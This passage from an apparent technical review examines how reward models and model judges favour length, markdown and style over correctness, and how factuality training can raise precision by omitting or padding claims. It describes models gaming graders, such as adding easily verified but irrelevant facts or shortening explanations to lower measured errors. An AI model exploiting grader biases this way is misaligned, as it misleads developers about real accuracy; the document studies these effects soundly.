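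A second test replaced the reward model with a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, whose scores presumably shouldn't depend on length. As the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive, the apparent effect of length grew in a raw comparison. The single-rewrite estimate changed slightly, and the RATE estimate hardly changed. Anyone can run the same check on their own data by changing only the mix of answers. If the estimate changes, the rewriting errors aren't cancelling.

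On several leading reward models, RATE found much smaller effects of length than raw comparisons did. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artifact of those comparisons. That is plausible for the models and two datasets they used, but the effect of length varies too much between judges for this to be a general rule.

### Correct and incorrect answers in three styles

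RATE estimates how much style changes a score, but not whether a judge would still choose a true answer over a better-presented false one. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving reward models a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, each in three styles.

For factual chat questions, they had GPT-4o write a correct answer and used a prompting trick to make it insert errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong answer, using answer keys and automatic tests. A further set of prompts concerns when a model should refuse. GPT-4o then removed the markdown from each answer and summarised the result, which gave nine pairings per prompt:

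| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The correct explanation scored 4.48. A version that named the wrong phenomenon, entanglement, scored 4.47, and a longer version with the same error scored 4.66.

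The original results show how often reward models scored the correct answer higher, when guessing would give 50%:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models, yet it did worse than guessing when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. On hard mathematics pairs, it was right only 28.4% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the reward models developers use in 2026.

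SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it prefers short or plain answers. That preference, rather than resistance to style, may explain why it had the highest accuracy on hard pairs. A judge that ignores style should score about the same in all three columns.

The grid also changes content more than its layout suggests. The concise versions are summaries. In the chat set, the correct detailed answers average 351 tokens and their concise versions 40, so most of the detail must be gone. Even removing markdown seems to have removed content from some answers. The correct answers in the refusal set shrank from 385 tokens to 172, more than headings and asterisks are likely to account for.

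A low hard score may therefore mean that a reward model prefers a long answer with one error to a correct summary that leaves most things out. This problem affects the normal column less, because both answers were rewritten the same way. Skywork still chose the wrong answer there a quarter of the time, so style can't be the only reason it misses errors.

Liu and colleagues also looked at chat models that other researchers had trained with four different reward models. The chat models lost less of their score under style control when their reward model did better on hard chat pairs. Four cases are weak evidence, but they support the idea that a reward model's style bias carries over into the model trained with it.

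### Comparing judges with people

RM-Bench treats any preference for formatting as a mistake, but human readers may share some of that preference. In the small test from *Judging the Judges*, two people judged 30 pairs and chose markdown over plain prose in 57% of their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

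The human figure of 57% is very uncertain. It comes from two annotators, the paper's author and a volunteer, who are too few to represent readers in general. They chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, and agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. The paper excludes another volunteer, who picked the first answer all 30 times. It gives the 57% a margin of about 13 points either way, so the true figure could be 70%. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference would still stand out, but Llama's 73% might not differ from the human rate.

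The judges' preference for markdown also depended on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics questions. For creative writing, Claude showed no preference on average and Gemini only a mild one. This pattern is consistent with the judges partly responding to a real advantage, since steps and formulas benefit from layout more than stories do. Each subject had only ten questions, though, and the paper doesn't break down the human verdicts by subject.

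In a separate test of length, a model was told to expand 50 answers without adding new facts, though 16 of the results came out shorter than the originals. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 percentage points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. When the shorter version was a good answer cut to about 40% of its length, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The judges could recognise missing content, but they disagreed about whether padding made an answer better or worse. A developer therefore has to test the particular judge before correcting for its length preference.

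### Self-preference and damaged citations

A judge may also favour answers that sound like its own, which could inflate the apparent gain from post-training if training makes a model write more like the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, measured self-preference as how often a judge picks its own answer minus how often a panel of other models picks that answer. The subtraction allows for the possibility that the judge's answer really is better.

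DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both competing answers in the same style. When both were humorous, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's excess preference for its own answers fell from 8.4 to 5.9 percentage points. That is a change of about a dozen verdicts in 500, which could be chance. When both were in an "attractive" style, the excess preference of the Llama 3.1 8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

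Part of self-preference therefore seems to be a preference for a familiar style. But the drop could also have occurred because the rewriting made the two answers more alike in content. To check this, Chen and colleagues plotted embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) for one model's answers before and after rewriting, and the two sets largely overlapped. Embeddings mostly reflect the topic, so this check would probably miss a small factual change, such as 1987 becoming 1978.

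Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, edited only the reference lists of answers to scientific questions. They worked with 169 pairs of answers and four model judges, none of which could open the sources. For each pair, they damaged one answer's references in one of four ways and measured how much less often a judge chose it:

| Edit to the reference list | Drop in preference |
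|---|---|
| Future publication years | 5.9 to 20.1 points across these three edits |
| Wrong past years | as above, and larger than for future years with every judge |
| Shuffled words in the titles | as above |
| Links swapped between titles | 2.0 to 4.0 points, significant for two judges |

These edits change content as well as style, so a careful judge should mark them down. But the penalties didn't match how serious the errors were. A publication date in the future is obviously impossible, yet every judge penalised it less than a wrong past date. The judges penalised swapped links least, even though these would send readers to the wrong papers.

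Random past years may have made the references look old, and the judges may have disliked that. But in a separate analysis of another dataset, Hou and colleagues found that the same four judges had no significant preference for newer citations. They leave open how much the judges were responding to the citations' validity. Since the answer text never changed, the results show that the reference list alone can move a judge's opinion of an answer by several points.

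### Ignoring style is not enough

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) use three measures together in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would be completely insensitive to style but useless. They took 600 research ideas from conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, while others added substance, removed it or introduced a logical flaw.

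The Style Bias Index measures how much the score moves when only the style changes. In the published formula, the score of the plain version appears twice and cancels, which leaves the average of

| score of the styled version − score of a neutral paraphrase |

Comparing with a paraphrase serves much the same purpose as RATE's second rewrite, because both texts have been through the rewriter. But because the index uses absolute values, random variation in a judge's scores raises it even if style has no effect.

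The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the judge gives the stronger idea a higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is the same share for pairs where the stronger idea is written plainly and the weaker one persuasively. Unaided judges reached 50.4% on the first measure and 55.4% on the second. A tie counts as a failure, so these figures may reflect frequent ties rather than guessing.

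Ji and colleagues then added a small model that gives the judge a description of an idea's style and a warning about what not to reward. The two rates rose to 75.9% and 89.9%, while the Style Bias Index fell only from 0.566 to 0.501. Tracking the index alone would have shown a modest improvement, but not the much larger one in recognising substance.

Some of the "style-only" versions also change the claims, for instance by stating them with more certainty, so a judge may have good reason to score them differently.

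### When a change of style changes the facts

All these experiments assume that a rewriter can change the style and leave the facts alone. The sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues published show how easily this fails, even though they had told GPT-4o to change nothing else:

| Requested change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a vowel | "My girlfriend" brought a film | "An ex-girlfriend" brought it |
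| Make it shorter | Foil "will definitely" keep things cool in the sun | Foil "can" do so |
| Make it negative | Certain vegetables are "popular choices" | They are "unpopular choices" |
| Make it negative | What a degree "is able to" do | What it "is unable to" do |
| Make it positive | Asks what "task rabbit" means | Explains that Task Rabbit is a service |

Claims changed even when the instruction was to start with a different letter or use fewer words, which are about as close to pure style as an instruction can get. Reversing sentiment changed claims too, but that is an extreme request, and it is hard to see how anyone could do it to a list of vegetables without changing a claim.

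Rewriting twice corrects for these errors when they stay in both rewrites, but not when they change with the style. The girlfriend was still an ex-girlfriend in the second rewrite, so that error would cancel. The claim about the degree changed in the first rewrite and changed back in the second. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the first rewrite and 0.109 for the second. RATE would attribute the whole difference between the rewrites to negative wording, though the negative version also made a different claim.

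On a factual test, a grader would mark the original Task Rabbit response as not attempted and the rewrite as an answer. If the explanation is correct, the rewriter has supplied knowledge that the first model didn't show. In the crossed comparison of two checkpoints, a strong rewriter could therefore fix the weaker checkpoint's mistakes and make the difference in content look too small.

The style-only training control described earlier, a second copy of the model trained on restyled answers, has the same problem. If the rewriter changed claims in those answers, the copy learns those changes along with the style. Keeping the claims intact doesn't fully solve this, because training on style can also change how readily a model gives a definite answer, as it did in Han's experiments.

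Suppose the style of a fully trained checkpoint adds 7 points to its judge score and its better content adds 5, for a total gain of 12. The style-only copy also gains 7 points for style but loses 2 because it leaves out useful explanations, for a total gain of 5. A developer who subtracts 5 from 12 will credit content with 7 points instead of 5. To catch this error, the developer should give the copy the same factual tests as the other checkpoints and record how many questions it attempts. If the factual content of its answers has changed, the copy is no longer a control for style alone.

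### A checklist for valid rewrites

1. Compare the two versions claim by claim and against any answer key, as in the crossed design. Also record every refusal that became an answer. Similar embeddings are not enough.

2. Use auditors who don't know which version is the original, which checkpoint wrote it or how the judge scored it. Sample each checkpoint and each direction of rewriting separately. The sample also has to be large enough. If auditors find no changed claims in 100 rewrites, the true failure rate could still be about 3%, which matters if the checkpoints differ by only a few points.

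3. Rewrite in both directions and compare rewritten text with rewritten text. For headings, this means adding them to plain answers, removing them from formatted ones, and then reversing each change. If the two directions give different effects, headings may really help some answers more than others, or the rewriter may be changing content in one direction. The claim-by-claim comparison should help to tell these apart.

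4. Repeat the experiment with a second rewriter from another developer. Neither rewriter should come from the judge's own model family, since the judge may favour its style. If the estimated effect depends heavily on the rewriter, publish both results. If the two agree, that is reassuring, but different models can share habits such as correcting typos, so the audit is still necessary.

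## Training aimed at factuality: truer answers or fewer claims

Ordinary preference training may reward style along with substance, so a developer can try adding a fact-checker to the reward. Several groups have done this since 2023, and most report large gains in precision, the share of claims that are true. Leaving out doubtful claims also raises precision, so the number of true claims in an answer matters as much as the precision.

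### The first factuality rewards

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used DPO with preferences chosen by a program. They sampled several answers to each prompt, such as a medical question or a request for a short biography. The program scored each answer for truthfulness and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

"Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality" tested two ways to score a model's claims. One was FActScore, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a small Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the frequency of the most common answer. This score rewards a model for writing about things it is sure of, even if the claim differs from its usual answer.

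The table shows the average number of true and false claims per answer, as FActScore counted them. The starting models had only gone through supervised fine-tuning.

| Model and task | Before | FActScore reward | Confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 true, 12.2 false | 14.8 true, 3.8 false | 10.6 true, 2.9 false |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 true, 5.2 false | 17.1 true, 2.0 false | 11.3 true, 2.1 false |
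| Llama 1, medical | 10.8 true, 6.3 false | 10.9 true, 4.5 false | 12.3 true, 6.9 false |
| Llama 2, medical | 11.8 true, 6.8 false | 12.5 true, 3.5 false | 11.4 true, 4.8 false |

The FActScore reward reduced the number of false claims in every row of the table without reducing the number of true ones. The confidence reward raised Llama 1's precision on biographies from 57% to 78%, but also removed about three true facts from each biography.

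The best-known figure from this work, a 58% lower error rate on biographies, compares the FActScore version of Llama 2 with Llama-2-Chat, Meta's RLHF model. Llama-2-Chat gave 19.0 true facts and 6.4 false ones. The FActScore version gave fewer false facts, but also about two fewer true ones. This comparison is also less controlled than one between matched checkpoints, because Meta trained its model on different data.

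FActScore supplied both the reward and the evaluation here, so its results need an independent check. Tian and colleagues paid people to compare Llama 1's answers with the relevant Wikipedia article and count the errors. By this count, the share of correct facts rose from 58% to 85% for biographies and from 66% to 84% for medical questions. The medical gain was real but smaller than FActScore had indicated, at 18 points instead of 27. The trained models also wrote simpler, less conversational sentences, which may have made automatic checking easier but is unlikely to explain why people found so many fewer errors.

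Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, kept human raters but asked them to mark errors instead of picking a favourite answer. Raters marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences with factual errors, and missing information. The model received passages along with each question, and a sentence counted as a factual error if the passages contradicted it or didn't support it. They trained three reward models to predict these marks, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model on a weighted sum of their scores.

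The researchers then removed one reward at a time. Without the relevance reward, answers grew by about three quarters because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, answers shrank by almost a quarter and contained more invented facts. The shorter answers were less accurate here because the model could add claims with little risk of error by copying them from the passages.

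Human raters found fewer factual errors after this training than after ordinary preference-based RLHF. They also judged the new answers more complete in 19.5% of pairs and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Wu and colleagues reported error rates, not counts of true and false claims, but the completeness ratings suggest that the model didn't improve just by saying less. The model was given passages containing the facts, so the result concerns how faithfully it uses a source and may not carry over to answering from memory.

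### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Tian and colleagues scored a fixed set of answers before training began. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues instead used online reinforcement learning, scoring new answers as the model wrote them during training. This requires fast checking, so they ran the steps of the VeriScore checker in parallel, which cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds.

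If an answer makes T claims and VeriScore finds support for F of them, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

where W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Precision alone favours short answers, so the second term rewards each additional supported claim, by a little less each time. The third term is meant to prevent a model from scoring well on the first two with true statements about something else, as an early version did when asked about Leon Wildes.

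The weights determine how well it does so. Suppose λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1, values that Chen and colleagues used, and the logarithm is natural. A useful answer that the judge prefers, with 30 of its 40 claims supported, scores 0.87. An off-topic answer that the judge rejects, with 40 of its 42 claims supported, scores 0.97. The judge's preference adds only as much reward as about ten points of precision, so a model can still gain by switching to a subject that is easy enough.

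Training started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers sampled ten answers per prompt and kept the most precise. For DPO, they paired answers that differed in precision but had lengths within about 10% of each other, because DPO otherwise learned to write short answers. The results are averages over six sets of prompts:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate against starting model |
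|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online RL | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported claims by over 25%, probably because the most precise of ten answers is often one that makes few claims. DPO increased the precision gain to 22.8 points and restored the lost detail, but the judge preferred the starting model's answers most of the time. Online reinforcement learning had almost the same precision as DPO, with somewhat more detail and a much higher win rate.

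All these numbers depend on models, but VeriScore checks claims one at a time, which limits the influence of style. The win rates come from GPT-4o's overall preference between two answers, so tone and formatting can affect them directly. GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to DeepSeek-V3 in 55.0% of comparisons, although R1's precision was 10 points lower and it made fewer supported claims. A win rate of 54.4% is therefore weak evidence about truth, and suggests only that GPT-4o didn't rate the new answers worse overall.

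Chen and colleagues used different models for grading in training and the final evaluation, so their model is less likely to have merely learned one grader's quirks. But both stages relied on VeriScore's method, and no person checked the results. The trained model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the starting model doesn't, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

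The researchers also varied the reward in the online stage:

| Reward | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
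| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The headline model, which had a 54.4% win rate, was trained without the detail term. That term was less necessary than one would expect from the argument for it, because the precision reward alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, because it makes the precision term slightly favour detail. If all claims are supported, an answer with 5 claims earns 0.83 and one with 30 earns 0.97.

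The relevance term made a clearer difference. Without it, adding the detail reward produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate, and Chen and colleagues found that the model was padding its answers with true but less relevant statements. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 11 points and slightly lowered precision. The term rewards a judge's general preference, so some of that rise could also come from style.

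### Fewer errors from shorter explanations

The clearest case of a model that appeared to improve by leaving things out comes from content moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether a post breaks a written policy. The model explained its reasoning and then gave a true-or-false verdict. In the simplest version, the reward depended only on whether the verdict matched an expert's label.

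During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became almost empty. The measured rate of factual errors, meaning inconsistencies with the policy in the prompt, also fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised error-detection model graded the explanations. Liu and colleagues call the improvement "largely an artifact" of the shorter outputs, because a model that makes fewer statements has fewer chances to make a detectable mistake.

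Suppose 5% of a model's statements are wrong, and errors occur independently. An explanation with 20 statements then has a 64% chance of containing at least one error, while one with 4 has a 19% chance. If training shortens explanations from 20 statements to 4, someone who counts explanations with errors will see a large improvement, although the model is as likely as before to get any given statement wrong. Counting errors per statement would avoid this problem.

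When supervised fine-tuning came before reinforcement learning, the explanations kept a stable format but contained more factual errors. The models wrote plausible arguments for the correct verdict, but the arguments didn't follow from the policy. Liu and colleagues responded by adding rewards for a target length and for the quality of the reasoning. These raised F1, a measure of how well the model identifies violations, from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another. This improvement in verdicts doesn't establish that the explanations became more accurate.

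### Two claims that rest on model judges

In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tried to correct preference data before training on it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer was labelled hallucinated and the rejected one factual, the researchers swapped them. They also had a model insert two or three errors into correct answers while keeping the answers fluent and confident. This was a sensible way to make pairs that differ mainly in their facts.

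F-DPO also changes the DPO loss. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, it subtracts a constant λ, set to 100, from the quantity in square brackets in the DPO formula. Ordinary DPO makes smaller updates once the model clearly favours the preferred answer. Subtracting 100 makes training keep widening the gap between the two answers' probabilities for much longer.

On prompts held out from training, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality fell from 42.4% to 8.4%. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 30.2%. But GPT-4o-mini assigned both these scores and the training labels, and its labelling instructions were to count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. The models may have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates as complete and precise. Its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings on a sample (a correlation of 0.8), but this doesn't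 rule out a bias towards answers from models trained on its labels.

Refusing harmful requests more often can also raise a model's factuality score, even if the model has gained no knowledge and makes just as many mistakes elsewhere, because a refusal makes hardly any factual claims. In one published example, a model that refused to write a guide to breaking an agency's encryption received 9 out of 10 for factuality. A model that complied received 1, and the rationale for that score cited the illegality of the act.

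The gains also shrank on AlpacaEval's more ordinary prompts, where no model's hallucination rate fell by more than 2 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. Most rates were already below 5%, which left little room to improve. Even on the held-out prompts, Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6%.

The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's score for picking the single true option (MC1) from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. The model can't skip a question, so omission doesn't explain the gain, though a preference for cautiously worded options might. The calculation should also be checked, because the MC1 scores are identical to those for MC3, a supposedly different measure, for every version of the model.

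Chaduvula and colleagues could distinguish truth from style by counting refusals separately and having an unrelated checker count the true and false claims in the remaining answers. They could also rewrite both models' answers in one style and score them again, which would show how much of GPT-4o-mini's preference depends on presentation.

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared four methods of preference training on LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable, and ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one step. Llama 3.1 70B judged how often each model's answer was at least as good as a reference answer. For summaries, a specialised classifier checked whether the source text supported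 each one. These are the results with little randomness in the models' answers:

| Method | AlpacaEval: factual | AlpacaEval: concise | Multi-step instructions: factual | Multi-step instructions: concise | Summaries: factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.0% | 53.4% | 75.8% | 56.5% | 83.0% |
| PPO | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.5% | 58.7% | 83.2% |
| DPO | 63.4% | 31.7% | 82.7% | 31.1% | 82.8% |
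| ORPO | 64.2% | 53.0% | 77.1% | 57.4% | 82.9% |
| KTO | 65.8% | 37.8% | 83.9% | 44.0% | 82.9% |

Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are the strongest on factuality. On AlpacaEval, DPO leads SFT by only 1.4 points across 805 prompts, which could easily be chance. DPO and KTO have larger leads on multi-step instructions, but their answers there were also by far the least concise. The definition of factuality included completeness, so a judge following it could reward a longer answer that was no more accurate.

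In one published example, the question was how long it takes to paint a room. The reference answer was about 8 hours, while a model answered 8 to 12 hours, depending on the level of detail and the painter's skill. The judge rated the model's answer more factual and less concise, though neither estimate is clearly wrong.

The paper's figures for PPO are inconsistent. A separate list of error rates implies that PPO scored 65.7% and 84.2% for factuality on the two sets of instructions, and 17.1% and 18.0% for conciseness. Those scores would make PPO the least concise method and about level with the best on factuality, whereas the paper's other figures make it the most concise and the least factual. Both versions fit the idea that the judge rates longer answers as more factual, although ORPO's good result on AlpacaEval doesn't.

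On summaries, where the classifier replaced the judge, all five models scored within half a point of one another. Staying faithful to a source is a different task from answering a question, so this doesn't prove that the other differences were only in style. Janiak and colleagues found that people agreed with the judge on factuality 77.6% of the time, but those people rated answers from four other models, so we can't tell from this whether the judge's mistakes favoured DPO or KTO.

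The researchers could test whether the five trained models differ in accuracy by giving them short questions with an answer key and recording how many each attempts. For longer answers, they could count the true and false claims, rewrite the answers to similar lengths without changing those claims, and have the judge evaluate them again. If DPO and KTO then lost their lead, length would likely explain why they had led.

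### Which gains survive a check on coverage

The matched-coverage test needs a confidence score for every claim. A simpler check is to count the true claims a model makes before and after training. If the number rises, omission alone can't explain the model's higher precision, because cutting claims from an answer can't add true ones.

The apparent improvement in content moderation fails this check because the explanations lost most of their content. F-DPO's judge scores and the comparison of four methods can't be checked without claim counts. Wu and colleagues' result probably passes for questions with supplied passages, because raters found the answers more complete and more accurate.

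In Tian and colleagues' work, Llama 2 trained with the FActScore reward clearly passes, with 17.1 true claims per biography instead of 12.2. For Llama 1, the rise from 13.8 to 14.8 is small, and deleting every false claim and nothing else from the old biographies would do almost as well. Real confidence scores never identify false claims that accurately, so the training still seems useful. The confidence reward doesn't pass on biographies, where both models made fewer true claims than before.

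Chen and colleagues' SFT stage doesn't pass either, but their online stage does, with 29.0 supported claims per answer instead of 23.5. However, the count doesn't measure whether those claims answer the same question, and results on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, suggest they may not. There, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had 54.8% precision, up from 22.2%, and made 20.2 supported claims per answer. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than 80 times larger, had 22.3% precision and made 10.9 supported claims. Training on a few thousand prompts is unlikely to have given a small model that much more knowledge of difficult subjects.

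A more plausible explanation is that the trained model learned to include easily verified statements. GPT-4o rated its answers better than the starting model's in only 47.1% of comparisons on these prompts. Tian and colleagues counted a fact in a medical answer as correct only if it was also relevant to the question. Applying that rule here would show how much of the increase in supported claims comes from relevant facts.

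## Matched checkpoints: what each training stage does to facts

In 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers to make them imitate it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reports that the imitations picked up ChatGPT's writing style but hardly any of its knowledge. Crowd workers rated them as competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests with known answers they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

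The researchers needed the base models' scores on the same tests, not just the ratings, to see how little the fine-tuning had added.

### Changing one step at a time

Matched checkpoints come from the same base model and differ in a single training step. A researcher gives them the same questions with the same prompt and the same decoding (the rule for choosing each token from the model's probabilities), so any difference in accuracy estimates the total effect of that step. The step can be a whole stage, as when someone tests a model before and after DPO, or one ingredient of a stage. For example, to find out how unfamiliar facts in the training data affect accuracy, a researcher can fine-tune one copy of a model on data that contains them and another copy on data that doesn't.

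Checkpoints are hard to compare fairly because they work best with different prompts. An assistant is trained with a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. A base model usually needs a few worked examples before it answers in the right format. If each checkpoint gets the prompt that suits it, the prompts differ as well as the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If both get the same prompt, one may do badly for reasons unrelated to facts. The safest course is to run every checkpoint with every prompt.

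The researcher should also compare the checkpoints question by question. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 50% to 47% after a training step, in this way:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 435 | 65 |
| Wrong before | 35 | 465 |

Only the 100 questions on which the checkpoints differ tell us anything about the change. If the model loses b right answers and gains c, out of n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

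√( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

which is 1.0 percentage point here. The 95% interval for the fall therefore runs from about 1 to 5 points. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of questions would get a standard error of 2.2 points, and an interval that includes no change at all. The paired table also shows 65 lost answers and 35 new ones, which the net loss of 30 conceals.

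That interval covers only the choice of questions. If the researcher trained the model again with the examples in a different order, the new checkpoint would score somewhat differently, and a single run can't show by how much. Suppose repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the researcher compares two trained versions, with R runs of each and n questions, the variance of the difference is roughly

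2 × 1.5² / R + 31.5² / n

where 31.5 is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the change on a single question in the table above. With one run of each version and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 2.3 points. Raising the number of questions to 22,000 lowers it only to 2.1, while five runs of each version on the original 1,000 questions lower it to 1.4. A researcher with one run per version can't even do this calculation, because nothing in the data reveals the 1.5.

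Developers usually release only one checkpoint per stage, so studies of released models usually can't measure how much results vary between training runs. Finding the same direction of change in several base models partly makes up for this, because a fluke in one training run is unlikely to recur in all of them.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the facts in its example answers, whether or not it knew them before. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects what the model already knew. They reused a design from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, each short question (such as what the capital of a state is) 20 times, with different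 worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did. Then they fine-tuned one copy on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and another on known facts only, and tested both on a separate set of known facts.

The copy trained on the mixed data learned the question format within one or two epochs (passes through the training data), and at that point answered 93% of questions about the held-out facts correctly. As it went on to learn the unknown facts, its accuracy fell to 78%. The copy trained only on known facts finished at 96%.

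The held-out set contains only facts that the model reliably knew, so the test can detect losses but hardly any gains. This limit applies equally to both copies, so it can't explain the gap between them. A more serious problem is that the known-only copy apparently trained on half as many examples, and so took fewer training steps.

Another experiment by Kaplan and colleagues makes it unlikely that this explains much. They invented places, assigned each one to a country, and varied only the names. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. After training on 10,000 invented places, accuracy on held-out facts had fallen 10.3 points from its peak with the realistic names and 2.1 points with the identifiers. With a million places, it fell 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the identifiers.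 The amount of training and the number of facts to store were the same for both kinds of name.

Two kinds of hybrid, made by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with identifier fragments, led to losses of 7.2 and 3.8 points. Before any fine-tuning, the model's internal representations of the four kinds of name differed in how closely they resembled those of real cities, and the losses followed the same order.

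Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern as interference. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes weights that the model also uses for similar names, which raises the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan. In their simplified mathematical account, this unwanted increase is proportional to the similarity between the two names' representations. If enough of these increases accumulate, "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" and the model gets Milan wrong.

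Two changes to the training prevented most of the loss. One was to update only the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The model then learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and it still answered correctly on 93% of the held-out facts. This suits a developer who wants to teach a format without adding facts.

The other change was self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

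loss = next-token loss + λ × (distance from an earlier copy's predictions)

The earlier copy is a snapshot of the model after one epoch on known facts. The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the snapshot's during training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With self-distillation, the model learned almost as many new facts as before (under 1.5 points fewer), while held-out accuracy fell only about 2 points from its peak. Penalising changes in the model's weights instead worked much less well.

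Real instruction data is rarely a clean list of facts, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. They used a language model to find the examples that contained facts, built test questions from them, and held some of these back. They used Llama 3.3 70B to rate answer quality on AlpacaEval.

| Training | AlpacaEval preference rate | Held-out facts right | Change from peak | Change from own start |
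|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 | +3.1 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 | +4.3 |

The 7.4-point loss is measured from 86.9%, the highest score in any of the runs. The highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one, so this baseline exaggerates the loss. Measured from the starting point, standard SFT lost 2.6 points and self-distillation gained 3.1. The gap between the two methods is 5.7 points with either baseline. The design supports this figure best because only the training method differs.

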